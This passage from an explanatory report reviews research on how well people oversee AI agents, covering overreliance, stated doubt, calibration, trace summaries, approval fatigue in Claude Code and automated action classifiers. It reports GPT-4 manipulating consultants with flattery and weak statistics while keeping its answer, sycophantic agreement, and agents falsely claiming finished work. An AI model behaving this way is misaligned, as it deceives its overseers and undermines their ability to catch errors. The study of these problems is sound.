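Benk and Miller report accuracy over all the puzzles, which doesn't show how people did when the AI was wrong. In July 2026, Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University in Rome, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro released five experiments, described by TecnoAndroid, that tested this directly. The 3,132 participants answered difficult questions and could always say that they did not know. Some saw suggestions from an AI that were all deliberately wrong.

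People who saw the AI's suggestions were much less likely to say "I don't know". Their accuracy fell to about a third of the level without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying people for correct answers and penalizing wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. The researchers use the term "Epistemia" for the wider condition in which people accept plausible AI answers instead of checking them. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave use a similar term, "cognitive surrender", for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

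These experiments come closer than the Anthropic trial to measuring missed errors, because the questions had correct answers. They also suggest that an agent's recommendation can lead people to give a confident wrong answer when they would otherwise have said "I don't know", a change that agreement rates don't measure. Colleagues then lose a reason to look further. If the clerk would have marked an invoice as unclear but marks it "pay" because of the agent's suggestion, the accounts department makes an error and also loses the warning that could have prompted a check.

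But if every suggestion in a test is wrong, the best strategy is to reject them all, so the test can't distinguish a reviewer who spots bad advice from one who distrusts everything. It also doesn't measure what people gain from an AI that is usually right. Difficult questions also differ from workplace checks, because someone who doesn't know an answer may have nothing to compare the AI's suggestion with, while a clerk can check it against the purchase order.

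### Consultants who argued with GPT-4

People who suspect an error may ask the AI to defend its answer. In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Kate Kellogg of MIT and colleagues at Harvard and Warwick studied what happened when consultants did this. The 72 consultants, from Boston Consulting Group, used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts, an average of about 60 per person, and classified the persuasive tactics in the model's replies.

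Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that when consultants questioned an answer, GPT-4 mostly defended it, and more forcefully the more they pushed. It first added statistics and other information to support its conclusion. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and gave new assurances of effort and transparency, but kept the conclusion. When questioned further, it used a wider mix of claims about credibility, logical arguments and attempts to build rapport.

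The researchers sort these tactics by Aristotle's three appeals. Appeals to credibility included admitting an error while calling it minor, and suggesting that the consultant had failed to supply some data. Appeals to logic used precise-looking figures and comparisons, some of them weakly supported. Appeals to emotion included saying "we" and repeating the consultant's language.

GPT-4 could tell a consultant "You are correct in your assessment" and still recommend the same brand. A person might take the politeness to mean that the model had reconsidered, since flattery from an AI usually suggests that it gives in too easily.

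The study suggests that being able to challenge an agent is not enough for people to oversee it well. A challenge helps only if the reply contains something the person can check, such as a source, a calculation or a reason to change the answer. For example, a clerk who asks whether an invoice is a duplicate learns more from the earlier payment record than from three paragraphs about how thoroughly the agent searched.

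It is less clear how much harm the persuasion did, because Walsh gives no figures for how many consultants changed their minds or ended up with a worse recommendation. Some of the escalation was also to be expected, since consultants who asked for a justification were asking for more arguments and numbers. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may respond differently to a challenge. Developers now write instructions about how models should respond, but only tests on current agents would show whether the behaviour has changed.

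The researchers advise employees to check facts outside the chat and to ask the model for neutral, academic answers. They also advise companies to have a second AI system criticise the first one's output. The advice to check facts elsewhere has the firmest basis, because a bank statement stays the same however persuasive the agent is. A second model could share the first one's biases, just as five research teams using the same agent might share biases.

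### A trial that could settle the question

None of these studies compares the two styles in a working agent on a task with known errors. To do that, researchers would randomly assign professionals to a directive agent or one that invites them to check its work. Both agents would use the same model and produce the same underlying work. A third group, this time also assigned at random, would do the task without an agent.

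The researchers would plant errors in the work without telling either version of the agent where they were. The version that invites checking would have to generate its own doubts, because if the researchers wrote them, they would decide in advance how often a warning coincided with an error, which is one of the main things the trial should find out. They should also score the errors that the agent flagged separately from those it missed.

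Most of the work should be correct, as it is in a real accounts department, so that the researchers can count needless objections as well as missed errors. They could then tell whether the second style made people better at spotting errors or only more suspicious. They would also record how often people followed the agent, how long they took, and how good the finished work was.

Such a trial would need more people than Anthropic's. Suppose reviewers catch 50% of planted errors with the directive version and 60% with the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about 65 reviewers in each group, each checking work with six planted errors, for a total of about 390 errors per group. They could need twice as many reviewers, because some people are better at catching errors than others, so one person's six results are not independent.

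Even if the groups differed, the researchers would not know which part of the style caused the difference. They could find out by varying the parts separately, for example by giving half of each group a firm recommendation and the other half only the evidence. Each extra comparison would need more professionals, each for an hour or more. An agent's developer could run this trial more cheaply inside its own product, if customers agreed to have errors planted in test projects.

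## Do stated uncertainty and questions help people find errors?

Researchers have tested most parts of the style that invites checking one at a time, usually with chatbots and quiz questions rather than agents at work. The most useful tests report people's accuracy separately for right and wrong AI answers, which shows whether a technique made people better at telling the two apart (higher sensitivity, or d′) or only more cautious.

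### "I'm not sure, but..."

The way an answer expresses certainty can change whether people rely on it. In an experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those that began with "I am certain it's". They also relied heavily on answers with no such phrase. An agent that leaves out its doubts can therefore lead people to rely on it more, because they treat a plain statement much like a confident one.

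Relying less on an answer helps only when the answer is wrong. In 2023, researchers tested this with 404 people in the United States, who each answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on half the questions. For some of the people who saw AI answers, half of those answers opened with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like".

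| | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% | – |
| AI that never expressed doubt | 88.5% | 33.0% | 0.76 |
| AI that sometimes did: answers without doubt | 92.2% | 43.6% | 1.26 |
| AI that sometimes did: answers with doubt | 89.2% | 52.0% | 1.29 |

Having the AI occasionally express uncertainty raised people's overall accuracy from 64% to 73%. That was still no better than the 74% accuracy of people who had no AI, because this AI was wrong so often.

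The researchers attached doubts equally to right and wrong answers, so the doubts gave no information about which answers were wrong. When the AI expressed doubt, people rejected more of its wrong answers and more of its right ones, and their sensitivity barely changed (last two rows of the table). But in both rows, sensitivity was well above that of people whose AI never expressed doubt. Hearing some doubt may have led people to check every answer more carefully. Other experiments need to confirm this, because the sensitivities are calculated from group averages and the researchers called their split between right and wrong answers exploratory.

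Doubt phrased impersonally ("It's unclear, but it seems like") worked less well. It raised people's accuracy from 33% to 48% when the AI was wrong, but lowered it from 95% to 83% when the AI was right.

If people react to first-person doubt in the same way however accurate the AI is, adding it at random would help only when more than about a quarter of the AI's answers are wrong. An accounts department would not keep an agent for long if it made that many errors matching invoices. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, people would be correct on about 87% of the answers with doubt and 90% of those without.

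Stated doubt may be more useful when people have something to check. In a preliminary study of AI answers with citations, stated doubt led people to check the citations more often. They then used fewer answers with mismatched citations, but about as many with matching ones.

### Putting doubt in the right places

An AI system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 90% of the answers it calls "90% certain" should be correct. But good calibration alone does not show a reviewer where the errors are.

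Suppose three agents each produce 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and a reviewer has time to check 200. Agent A calls every output "90% certain". It is perfectly calibrated, but the reviewer can only pick outputs at random and will come across about 20 errors. Agent B is also perfectly calibrated, but it calls 800 outputs "98% certain", of which 784 are correct, and the other 200 "58% certain", of which 116 are correct. A reviewer who checks those 200 doubtful outputs will look at 84 of the 100 errors. Agent C uses the same two labels as often as B but assigns them at random, so its 200 doubtful outputs contain only about 20 errors, no more than the reviewer would come across by picking outputs at random.

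Recent models fall between B and C. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, the models were 88% confident and right 79% of the time. They were right more often when they were more confident, but they were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In the hardest version of one task, guessing someone's age at death to within a year, their stated chance of being right was 34%, while the true chance was about 10%.

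This pattern is unhelpful to reviewers, who most need a warning when the work is hard. The models were also overconfident when judging whether a given answer was true, which is similar to an agent checking its own work. The five reasoning models did better than the others on the age task, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 4 percentage points, compared with 15 for the others. All 11 models are now at least a generation old. A developer can also correct a consistent bias by comparing an agent's past confidence with its results.

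Even a well-calibrated model may not sound as confident or as doubtful as it should. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the probability that a model assigned internally to its answer with the probability that people thought the answer was correct after reading the model's explanation. The 301 participants saw explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, which newer models have long since replaced.

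People who read the models' usual explanations overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at judging accuracy. The researchers then had the models write explanations that sounded unsure, fairly sure or very sure. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people estimated its accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

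This is some of the best evidence that stated doubt can help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The medical experiment helps explain why, because the doubts there were unrelated to the errors, whereas here they gave people information they could not get from the usual text. However, participants only estimated probabilities and did not have to find or correct a mistake. The method is also harder to apply to agents, because a model can assign a probability to a quiz answer, but an agent that has taken fifty steps to reconcile invoices has no single probability to report.

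Training may also discourage agents from expressing uncertainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* examined the human ratings that developers use to train models and found that people marked down text that expressed uncertainty. Training on such ratings will tend to make an agent sound more certain than it should.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing steps, such as making a clerk give a verdict before seeing the agent's, are meant to stop people from deferring by habit. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested such steps and found that they reduced overreliance, but that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites this experiment as a case where what people like differs from what helps them. In the 2021 experiment, forcing helped people more if they had a high "need for cognition",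 meaning that they enjoy thinking hard. Forcing may therefore do least for the people most inclined to accept an answer without thinking.

People who accept less bad advice from an AI aren't necessarily better at telling it from good advice. Those who commit to an answer first may stick to it out of pride and reject good advice as well. Requiring an answer first also takes time. At 30 seconds per invoice, it would add an hour and 46 minutes to a clerk's review of 212 invoices, or five minutes if required only for the ten largest.

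A gentler way to make people think is to ask a question that leads them to work out why a claim is flawed, instead of explaining the flaw. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested this in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023) and found that people who received questions were better at recognising logically flawed claims than people who received explanations. This kind of question directs attention to a particular step in the reasoning, which a general warning does not.

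For the duplicate invoices, a good question would be "Does a new invoice number always mean a new purchase?" But an agent that assumes it does has no reason to ask, so the question would probably have to come from a second system or a checklist written by someone who knows the suppliers.

### Arguments for both answers

An agent could also present the case against its own answer. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Modulo Research, tested this. The 192 participants each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They guessed first, then questioned a chatbot and answered again. They knew the chatbot was usually but not always right. When asked directly, it was right on exactly three of each person's four questions. Half the participants first read AI-written arguments for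 both answers.

People's first guesses were right 55% of the time. After using the chatbot, the group without the arguments got 69% of answers right and the group with them got 73%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People would have got 75% right if they had accepted the chatbot's direct answer every time.

People who had read both arguments were more accurate than the others when the chatbot was wrong, a benefit that the total doesn't show. But they moved less towards its answer in general, and the researchers found no clear sign that they were selective about when they did so. Their probability estimates were also worse, with an average error score of 0.376 compared with 0.329 in the other group (lower is better). The arguments seem to have made people defer less to the chatbot without clearly improving their judgment.

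Across both groups, people got 72 of the 192 questions right (38%) when the chatbot's direct answer was wrong. The overall results imply that they got about 82% right when the direct answer was correct. The researchers read the 72 conversations. In 20 of them, the chatbot gave the correct answer during the conversation. In another 40, people caught the chatbot contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. Asking the same thing in different ways can therefore expose an error, at least with an older model that contradicted itself often.

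But questioning an AI for longer doesn't necessarily lead to better answers. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with a model had beaten both people and models working alone. On general knowledge questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. People may have done well by answering what they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. Harder questions probably also led to longer conversations, so the extra messages may not have caused the wrong answers.

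The team's main experiment gave people far more time. The peer-reviewed version, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), reports on 106 freelancers in the UK who answered 48 similar questions over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half of the freelancers also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

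After about 16 hours of research each, people without the research questions were right 74% of the time and people with them 73%. They could have scored 75% by agreeing with GPT-4 every time, without any research. The research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Many treated a failure to find contradicting evidence as support for the answer. One participant who had reached a wrong answer wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

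People who were given the research questions were just as easily drawn to GPT-4's wrong answers as those who weren't, and they were less convinced by its right ones. Experts judged that only 39% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer. A list of things to check can therefore waste a reviewer's time if the model that made the mistake also writes the list.

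These participants were checking answers in fields they did not know, so the results apply more directly to a manager who uses an agent for work outside their own field than to an accounts clerk who checks invoices. The clerk knows invoices and can compare each one with a purchase order, whereas a layperson who searches the web for a point of evidence law may not recognise the right page.

### Courtesy, agreement and invitations to check

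An agent invites checking if, for example, it tells a clerk that an invoice has the same amount and delivery date as one paid in March. People often describe such an agent as humble or polite, but an agent can be courteous or agreeable without giving the clerk anything to check. It is courteous if it asks the clerk to "please approve these 208 invoices when convenient". It is agreeable if it confirms the clerk's guess that an invoice is not a duplicate, whatever the records show.

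Courtesy may still have some effect. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave 120 students a chatbot to help with 30 difficult multiple-choice questions. The chatbot gave false but plausible answers to nine of them. Some students had a neutral-toned chatbot, and others had one that used polite phrases such as "with respect".

The students scored 68% with the neutral chatbot and 69% with the polite one, compared with 39% for another 76 students who had no chatbot. Sensitivity was 0.79 with the neutral chatbot and 0.80 with the polite one, on the researchers' scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Students with the polite chatbot were also more cautious about accepting answers and found the quiz more mentally demanding.

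The effect could be larger than those figures suggest. The published rates at which students accepted answers appear to be shares of all 30 questions, since they would otherwise be hard to reconcile with the quiz scores. If so, students accepted about 91% of the neutral chatbot's right answers and 83% of its false ones, compared with 89% and 67% for the polite chatbot. Students using the polite chatbot would then have been better at telling right answers from false ones, but would still have accepted most of the false ones.

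It is less certain that politeness caused the gain. The researchers used AI to rewrite the neutral answers politely, and this sometimes changed more than the tone. In one example, the chatbot falsely credits Hearst Castle in California to an invented architect. The polite version adds that his role "warrants polite further inquiry", which nearly invites students to check. The polite version of the correct answer has no such phrase. If other false answers contained similar hints, students may have been responding to the hints rather than the politeness.

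Sycophancy is a more serious problem for oversight. The research that Mitchell and colleagues cite shows that people like being agreed with, but it does not show how many more errors they miss as a result.

An agent's agreement could cause harm. Suppose a clerk challenges 40 of an agent's verdicts, of which 20 are wrong. If a sycophantic agent backs down all 40 times, the clerk can't tell from its reversals which verdicts were wrong. If another agent backs down on 16 of the 20 wrong verdicts and 2 of the 20 right ones, its reversals are useful evidence of an error. The second agent may seem more stubborn, but it is much more useful to argue with. Refusing to back down isn't always good, though, as the consultants who argued with GPT-4 found.

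### Questions before the work starts

Clarifying questions are meant to prevent a different kind of error, in which the agent does good work on the wrong task. Language models have often failed to ask them. Zheng and colleagues cite research in which models did much less than people to establish a shared understanding and tended to carry on as if it already existed.

Their own experiment tested what happens after an AI does ask. The 180 participants each used a chatbot for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York, each with three fixed requirements. Half first answered two questions about their preferences, and the chatbot's answer followed those preferences. For each participant, one of the chatbot's three answers met every requirement, and the other two each broke one.

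| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty answers where the person named the error | 38% | 30% |
| Average time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

As intended, the chatbot's questions reduced how often people asked for a change to suit their preferences, to 11% of cases, compared with 19% when it asked none. People were also more satisfied and felt better understood when it asked questions.

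But they also accepted more faulty answers. Acceptance rose by a similar amount for correct and faulty answers, so people became more willing to accept any answer but hardly better at telling the two apart (sensitivity was roughly 0.56 without questions and 0.66 with them). They felt less need to double-check, although they did not report more trust in the chatbot. The share of errors they named fell from 38% to 30%, but this could be due to chance.

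People were more likely to miss errors in the parts the chatbot had asked them about. They named 23% of the errors in those parts, compared with 37% in the others. In the smart-lock task, for example, the chatbot might ask whether the person wanted to install the lock themselves, then recommend one that suited their answer but would arrive in two weeks, when the task required installation within one. People may have felt that the discussion had settled the matter, or they may have read less critically because the text matched their own choice. The experiment could not separate these explanations.

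The same thing could easily happen with invoices. If an agent asks what tolerance to use for price differences and the clerk says £5, the clerk may later skim invoices with rounding differences. One of them might be within the tolerance but in the wrong currency. The question would still be worth asking because it keeps the agent from applying the wrong rule to every invoice. But it may lower r, the chance that the clerk catches an error when asked to check, and a calculation based only on the time spent answering would leave this out. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the system run its own extra checks on the parts a question has covered.

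The experiment used low-stakes choices with answers the researchers had written in advance, so it doesn't show how often an agent's questions would improve real work. Other kinds of error may be even harder to spot. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken requirement, but only one found a statement that contradicted its source.

### Separating better judgement from caution

The best evidence for helping people tell correct AI answers from wrong ones is for wording that matches the model's real confidence and for questions that direct people to a flaw in the reasoning. Expressing doubt also looks promising when it leads people to check a source. Opposing arguments and randomly placed doubt mostly make people less willing to accept the AI's answers, and clarifying questions make them more willing. Cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a problem before they accept the AI's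 answer, reduces overreliance, but this could be because people judge the answers better or because they become more cautious.

An experiment with a working agent could test whether stated doubts help reviewers by pointing to likely errors or just by reminding them to check. All reviewers would receive the same work, with the same errors. One group would see no doubts, a second would see doubts where the agent was least confident, and a third would see the same number of equally specific doubts on randomly chosen outputs. If the second and third groups found errors equally well, any benefit over the first group would come from the reminder to check rather than from the agent's knowledge of its own weak points.

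Suppose that when an agent states no doubts, reviewers flag 40% of faulty outputs and 10% of sound ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.03. If adding doubts at random leads them to flag 55% of faulty outputs and 18% of sound ones, d′ is still about 1.04, so they flag more outputs but are hardly better at telling faulty from sound. If the agent states its real doubts and reviewers then flag 60% of faulty outputs and still only 10% of sound ones, d′ rises to about 1.53.

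The researchers should also record whether reviewers can name the error, as Zheng and colleagues did. A reviewer who sends back an invoice because it "looks odd" may be right by luck, but one who writes that the company already paid the same bill in March has found the error. They should also calculate d′ separately for outputs on which the agent expressed no doubt, in case its warnings about other outputs make reviewers less careful with these.

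## Can people catch mistakes from an agent's trace and approval prompts?

When an agent takes many steps to finish a task, people can do more than read its stated doubts. They can correct its plan before it starts, approve or block its actions while it works, and inspect the finished result. Magentic-UI, an open-source program from Microsoft whose agent browses the web, runs code and handles files, lets people do all three. Researchers have used it to study which mistakes people catch.

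*Magentic-UI* (2025), the paper that introduced the program, gives the example of an employee booking a shuttle. The employee types the request, then edits the agent's plan to include the right booking link and pick-up spot. While the agent works, the employee can take over its browser, for instance to change seats. The agent stops so the employee can enter payment details and approve the booking. At the end, it presents its answer with a summary of how it got there.

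Throughout the task, the program also displays a trace that lists the planned steps, describes each action, summarises groups of actions and keeps browser screenshots. Clicking an icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot, so a person can often find the web page that part of an answer came from.

### What people miss in a full trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) reports three studies of how well people check this agent's work. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who already knew something about agents. In the first study, participants had the agent do three tasks at once: put a Hawaiian pizza in an online basket, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and work out what a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

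Participants and the agent together failed one of nine attempts at the pizza task, five of ten at the recipe task and ten of twelve at the aquarium task, excluding runs that hit technical errors or ran out of time. Overall, they failed 16 of 31 attempts, although participants could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again.

Most of the mistakes were small, but they changed the answer. In six aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the correct answer. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. One of them happened to be watching at the right moment.

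In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items added to the basket, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed only two in the basket. The correct information was also visible on the gauges in Skitka's cockpit.

Other participants noticed a warning sign but carried on. One remarked that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, which defeated the purpose, and then decided to trust it anyway. Many found the trace long and repetitive, so they looked mainly at the final answer and investigated only if something seemed wrong. This catches mistakes that produce strange answers, but a saving calculated from a guessed price looks as plausible as one calculated from the real price.

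Checking the plan would not have prevented most of these failures. It was sensible to plan to look up the prices, add them and subtract one total from the other. The agent made its assumptions later, when it ran into something the plan did not cover.

### Shorter summaries

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried three ways to condense the trace. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A "citation" summary briefly explained the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. A "specification" listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements for a correct answer, such as a train search covering only Fridays, and ticked each requirement the agent had met.

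Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used these summaries to judge finished tasks.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People who used the specification caught the most errors and accepted every right answer, so they weren't simply more suspicious. But each summary came with different tasks, and those for the specification may have been easier. The percentages for wrong answers also come from only 23 judgements per summary, of which people got 9, 12 and 15 right. People spent longer with the specification and went back to the full trace more often, which could explain some of the benefit.

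### Why a reasonable process misleads

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable."

A sensible-looking process is weak evidence that an answer is right, because the process behind most wrong answers looks sensible too. Suppose 10% of an agent's answers are wrong, and its process looks sensible for 95% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. Seeing a sensible process lowers the chance of an error only from 10% to about 9.5%. In the aquarium task, a flowchart box labelled "find the youth price" would look the same whether the agent had found the price or guessed it.

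Many errors also come from steps the agent didn't take, which a trace mostly doesn't record. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent hadn't scrolled down to the relevant examples. A reviewer can confirm each recipe on the list and still not know that some are missing. One participant in the third study said they could check particular facts but had to trust that the search was complete.

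### Faster checking and more false confidence

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the person to the relevant highlighted text and screenshot. A green tick meant the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant its status was still unknown, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted it.

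Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with this interface and four with the standard trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per task and could search the web.

The researchers report the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. They treat 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

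| | Standard trace | New interface | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when people found the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when people missed the error (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The accuracy figures correspond to 37 correct verdicts out of 48 with the new interface and 35 with the other. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The two extra correct verdicts reflect a drop in false alarms from two to none. People using the new interface found errors faster but did not find more of them, and they were more confident when they missed one.

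The green ticks may have caused some of that confidence. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's own trace, so a requirement that the trace wrongly recorded as met also got a tick. People also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

The samples are small, so the numbers are rough. The intervals for accuracy and speed both include zero, so the new interface could have made people somewhat less accurate or much more accurate. The interval for confidence barely excludes zero. It is based on 11 missed errors with each interface, and the calculation doesn't account for some of those coming from the same person. The studies are better evidence of how people miss errors, since participants in two of them justified wrong verdicts by pointing to a reasonable process. The studies may also understate the problem, because the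 participants were familiar with agents and were told to judge the answer, and several said they would check less in everyday life.

### Reading logs for three months

An hour-long session can't show how people cope when reading logs is part of their job. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The tutors reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and the course's 159 students, and each had to give feedback on at least five a week.

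The workload was manageable, but the tutors found the task repetitive and couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything. The lecturer wanted to assess the quality of the feedback before acting on it, so the team used it only once, in week nine, to revise the assistant's instructions.

In the same week, the researchers added several features to the interface. Tutors liked a filter for choosing which conversations to review, and a page for sharing odd conversations gave them a sense of community. They could also message students directly and read comments on their own feedback. Even so, they remained unsure whether their work mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that interface design cannot make up for the problem when overseers' reports don't affect what the system does.

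An accounts clerk who flags suspicious invoices and never hears what happened to them could lose interest in the same way. The study followed only eight people and recorded how they experienced the work, but did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes they found.

### What people do with approval prompts

An approval prompt takes much less reading than a trace because it shows one action for the person to allow or refuse. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the company's coding agent originally asked for approval before every file change and shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system).

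Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users accept 97% of approval prompts but reject 39% of plans when the agent presents a whole plan. People may find a plan easier to judge, or they may have more preferences about it, since someone can reject a safe plan for taking the wrong approach.

An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If only one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Someone has to plant dangerous commands to find out whether people notice them.

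Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous commands in approval prompts, using 1,053 paid testers who thought they were taking part in a general coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is direct evidence of approval fatigue.

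By the earlier calculation of when an agent should ask, if reviewers caught only 13.6% of errors, a two-minute question would be worth asking only if an uncaught error would waste almost five hours or more.

Anthropic also tested an automated check on the same commands, using a separate AI classifier that reviews each action before the agent takes it. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers caught only six that the check allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, hardly more than the check alone.

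The testers worked in a practice environment, so they had no code or data of their own to lose. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Without that false alarm rate, nobody can calculate d′ or tell whether tired testers became worse at recognising danger or just more willing to approve everything. Anthropic also sells the product, and its users get more work done when it interrupts them less.

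Its data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval included serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. These data are harder to interpret because an AI model graded the sessions and because users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

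### From approving to interrupting

Many people avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

People who have used Claude Code for longer give it more freedom but also interrupt it more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic analysis from February 2026. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it for around 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted it in about 9% of its work steps, compared with 5% for new users.

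Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent, with beginners approving each step, so that they have little need to interrupt, and experienced users letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. That could be a better use of attention, but the data don't show whether experienced users step in at the right moments, and someone who interrupts often could still miss an important command. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

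On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops, asked for clarification of a vague request in 13%, and requested approval in only 11%. Offering a choice or asking for clarification is closer to the checking-inviting style than a permission prompt is, because the person can contribute more than a "yes".

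### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Developers who read an agent's code closely don't necessarily examine its actions closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the others, 67% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

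The share of people who often approved an action without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside tools. These actions can do damage that doesn't appear in the code. An agent might send customer records to an outside service even though the program it writes has no errors.

Wu and colleagues suggest that code is easier to check than an approval prompt because a developer can look at a diff, which shows exactly which lines changed, and return to it later. To answer an approval prompt, the developer has to predict what an action will do while in the middle of other work. Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action, such as destructive commands, without scrutiny. The diff may have given them something concrete to check, or they may be more careful people.

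Developers who knew about the dangers of agents tended to check agents' actions less closely. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to review the approval requests they did receive less closely.

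These are developers' own descriptions of their habits, and quickly approving a familiar, harmless command is sensible. Wu and colleagues did not count how many harmful actions developers approved.

Developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues struggled to review code that an agent had written, and some took the shortcut of treating passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. Passing tests are better evidence than a confident summary because testing involves running the code. But a test that checks whether every paid invoice has a matching purchase order would miss all three duplicates in the earlier example. If the agent writes both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can cause errors in both.

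### The agent's own account

People often read only the agent's final report, which can be wrong. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of developers said their agents often claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken.

Sometimes even the agent has no indication that anything is wrong. *Three tips we learnt from benchmarking Claude as a quant analyst* describes how Nesta, a British research and innovation foundation, tested Claude on data analysis tasks from the foundation's past work. One task was to combine messy spreadsheets into a single dataset. Claude succeeded every time until the testers used data in which the reporting method had changed partway through the series, so figures from before and after the change were not comparable without an adjustment.

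The testers varied how much they told the agent about the change:

| Instruction | Runs that handled the change correctly |
|---|---|
| Deal with changes in reporting and methodology as appropriate | None |
| The same, with the year of the change | About 20% |
| The exact change in definition | All |

In every run in the first row, the agent confidently produced a clean but wrong dataset. A reviewer who checked the columns, totals and code for errors might have missed the problem, which was in what the numbers meant. In another task, the agent's description of its method sounded reasonable but didn't match its code, and the method in the code wasn't valid either. Nesta first ran the tests on Claude Opus 4.6 and saw no change with the newer Fable 5. Nesta doesn't say how many runs it did, so the 20% could be rough.

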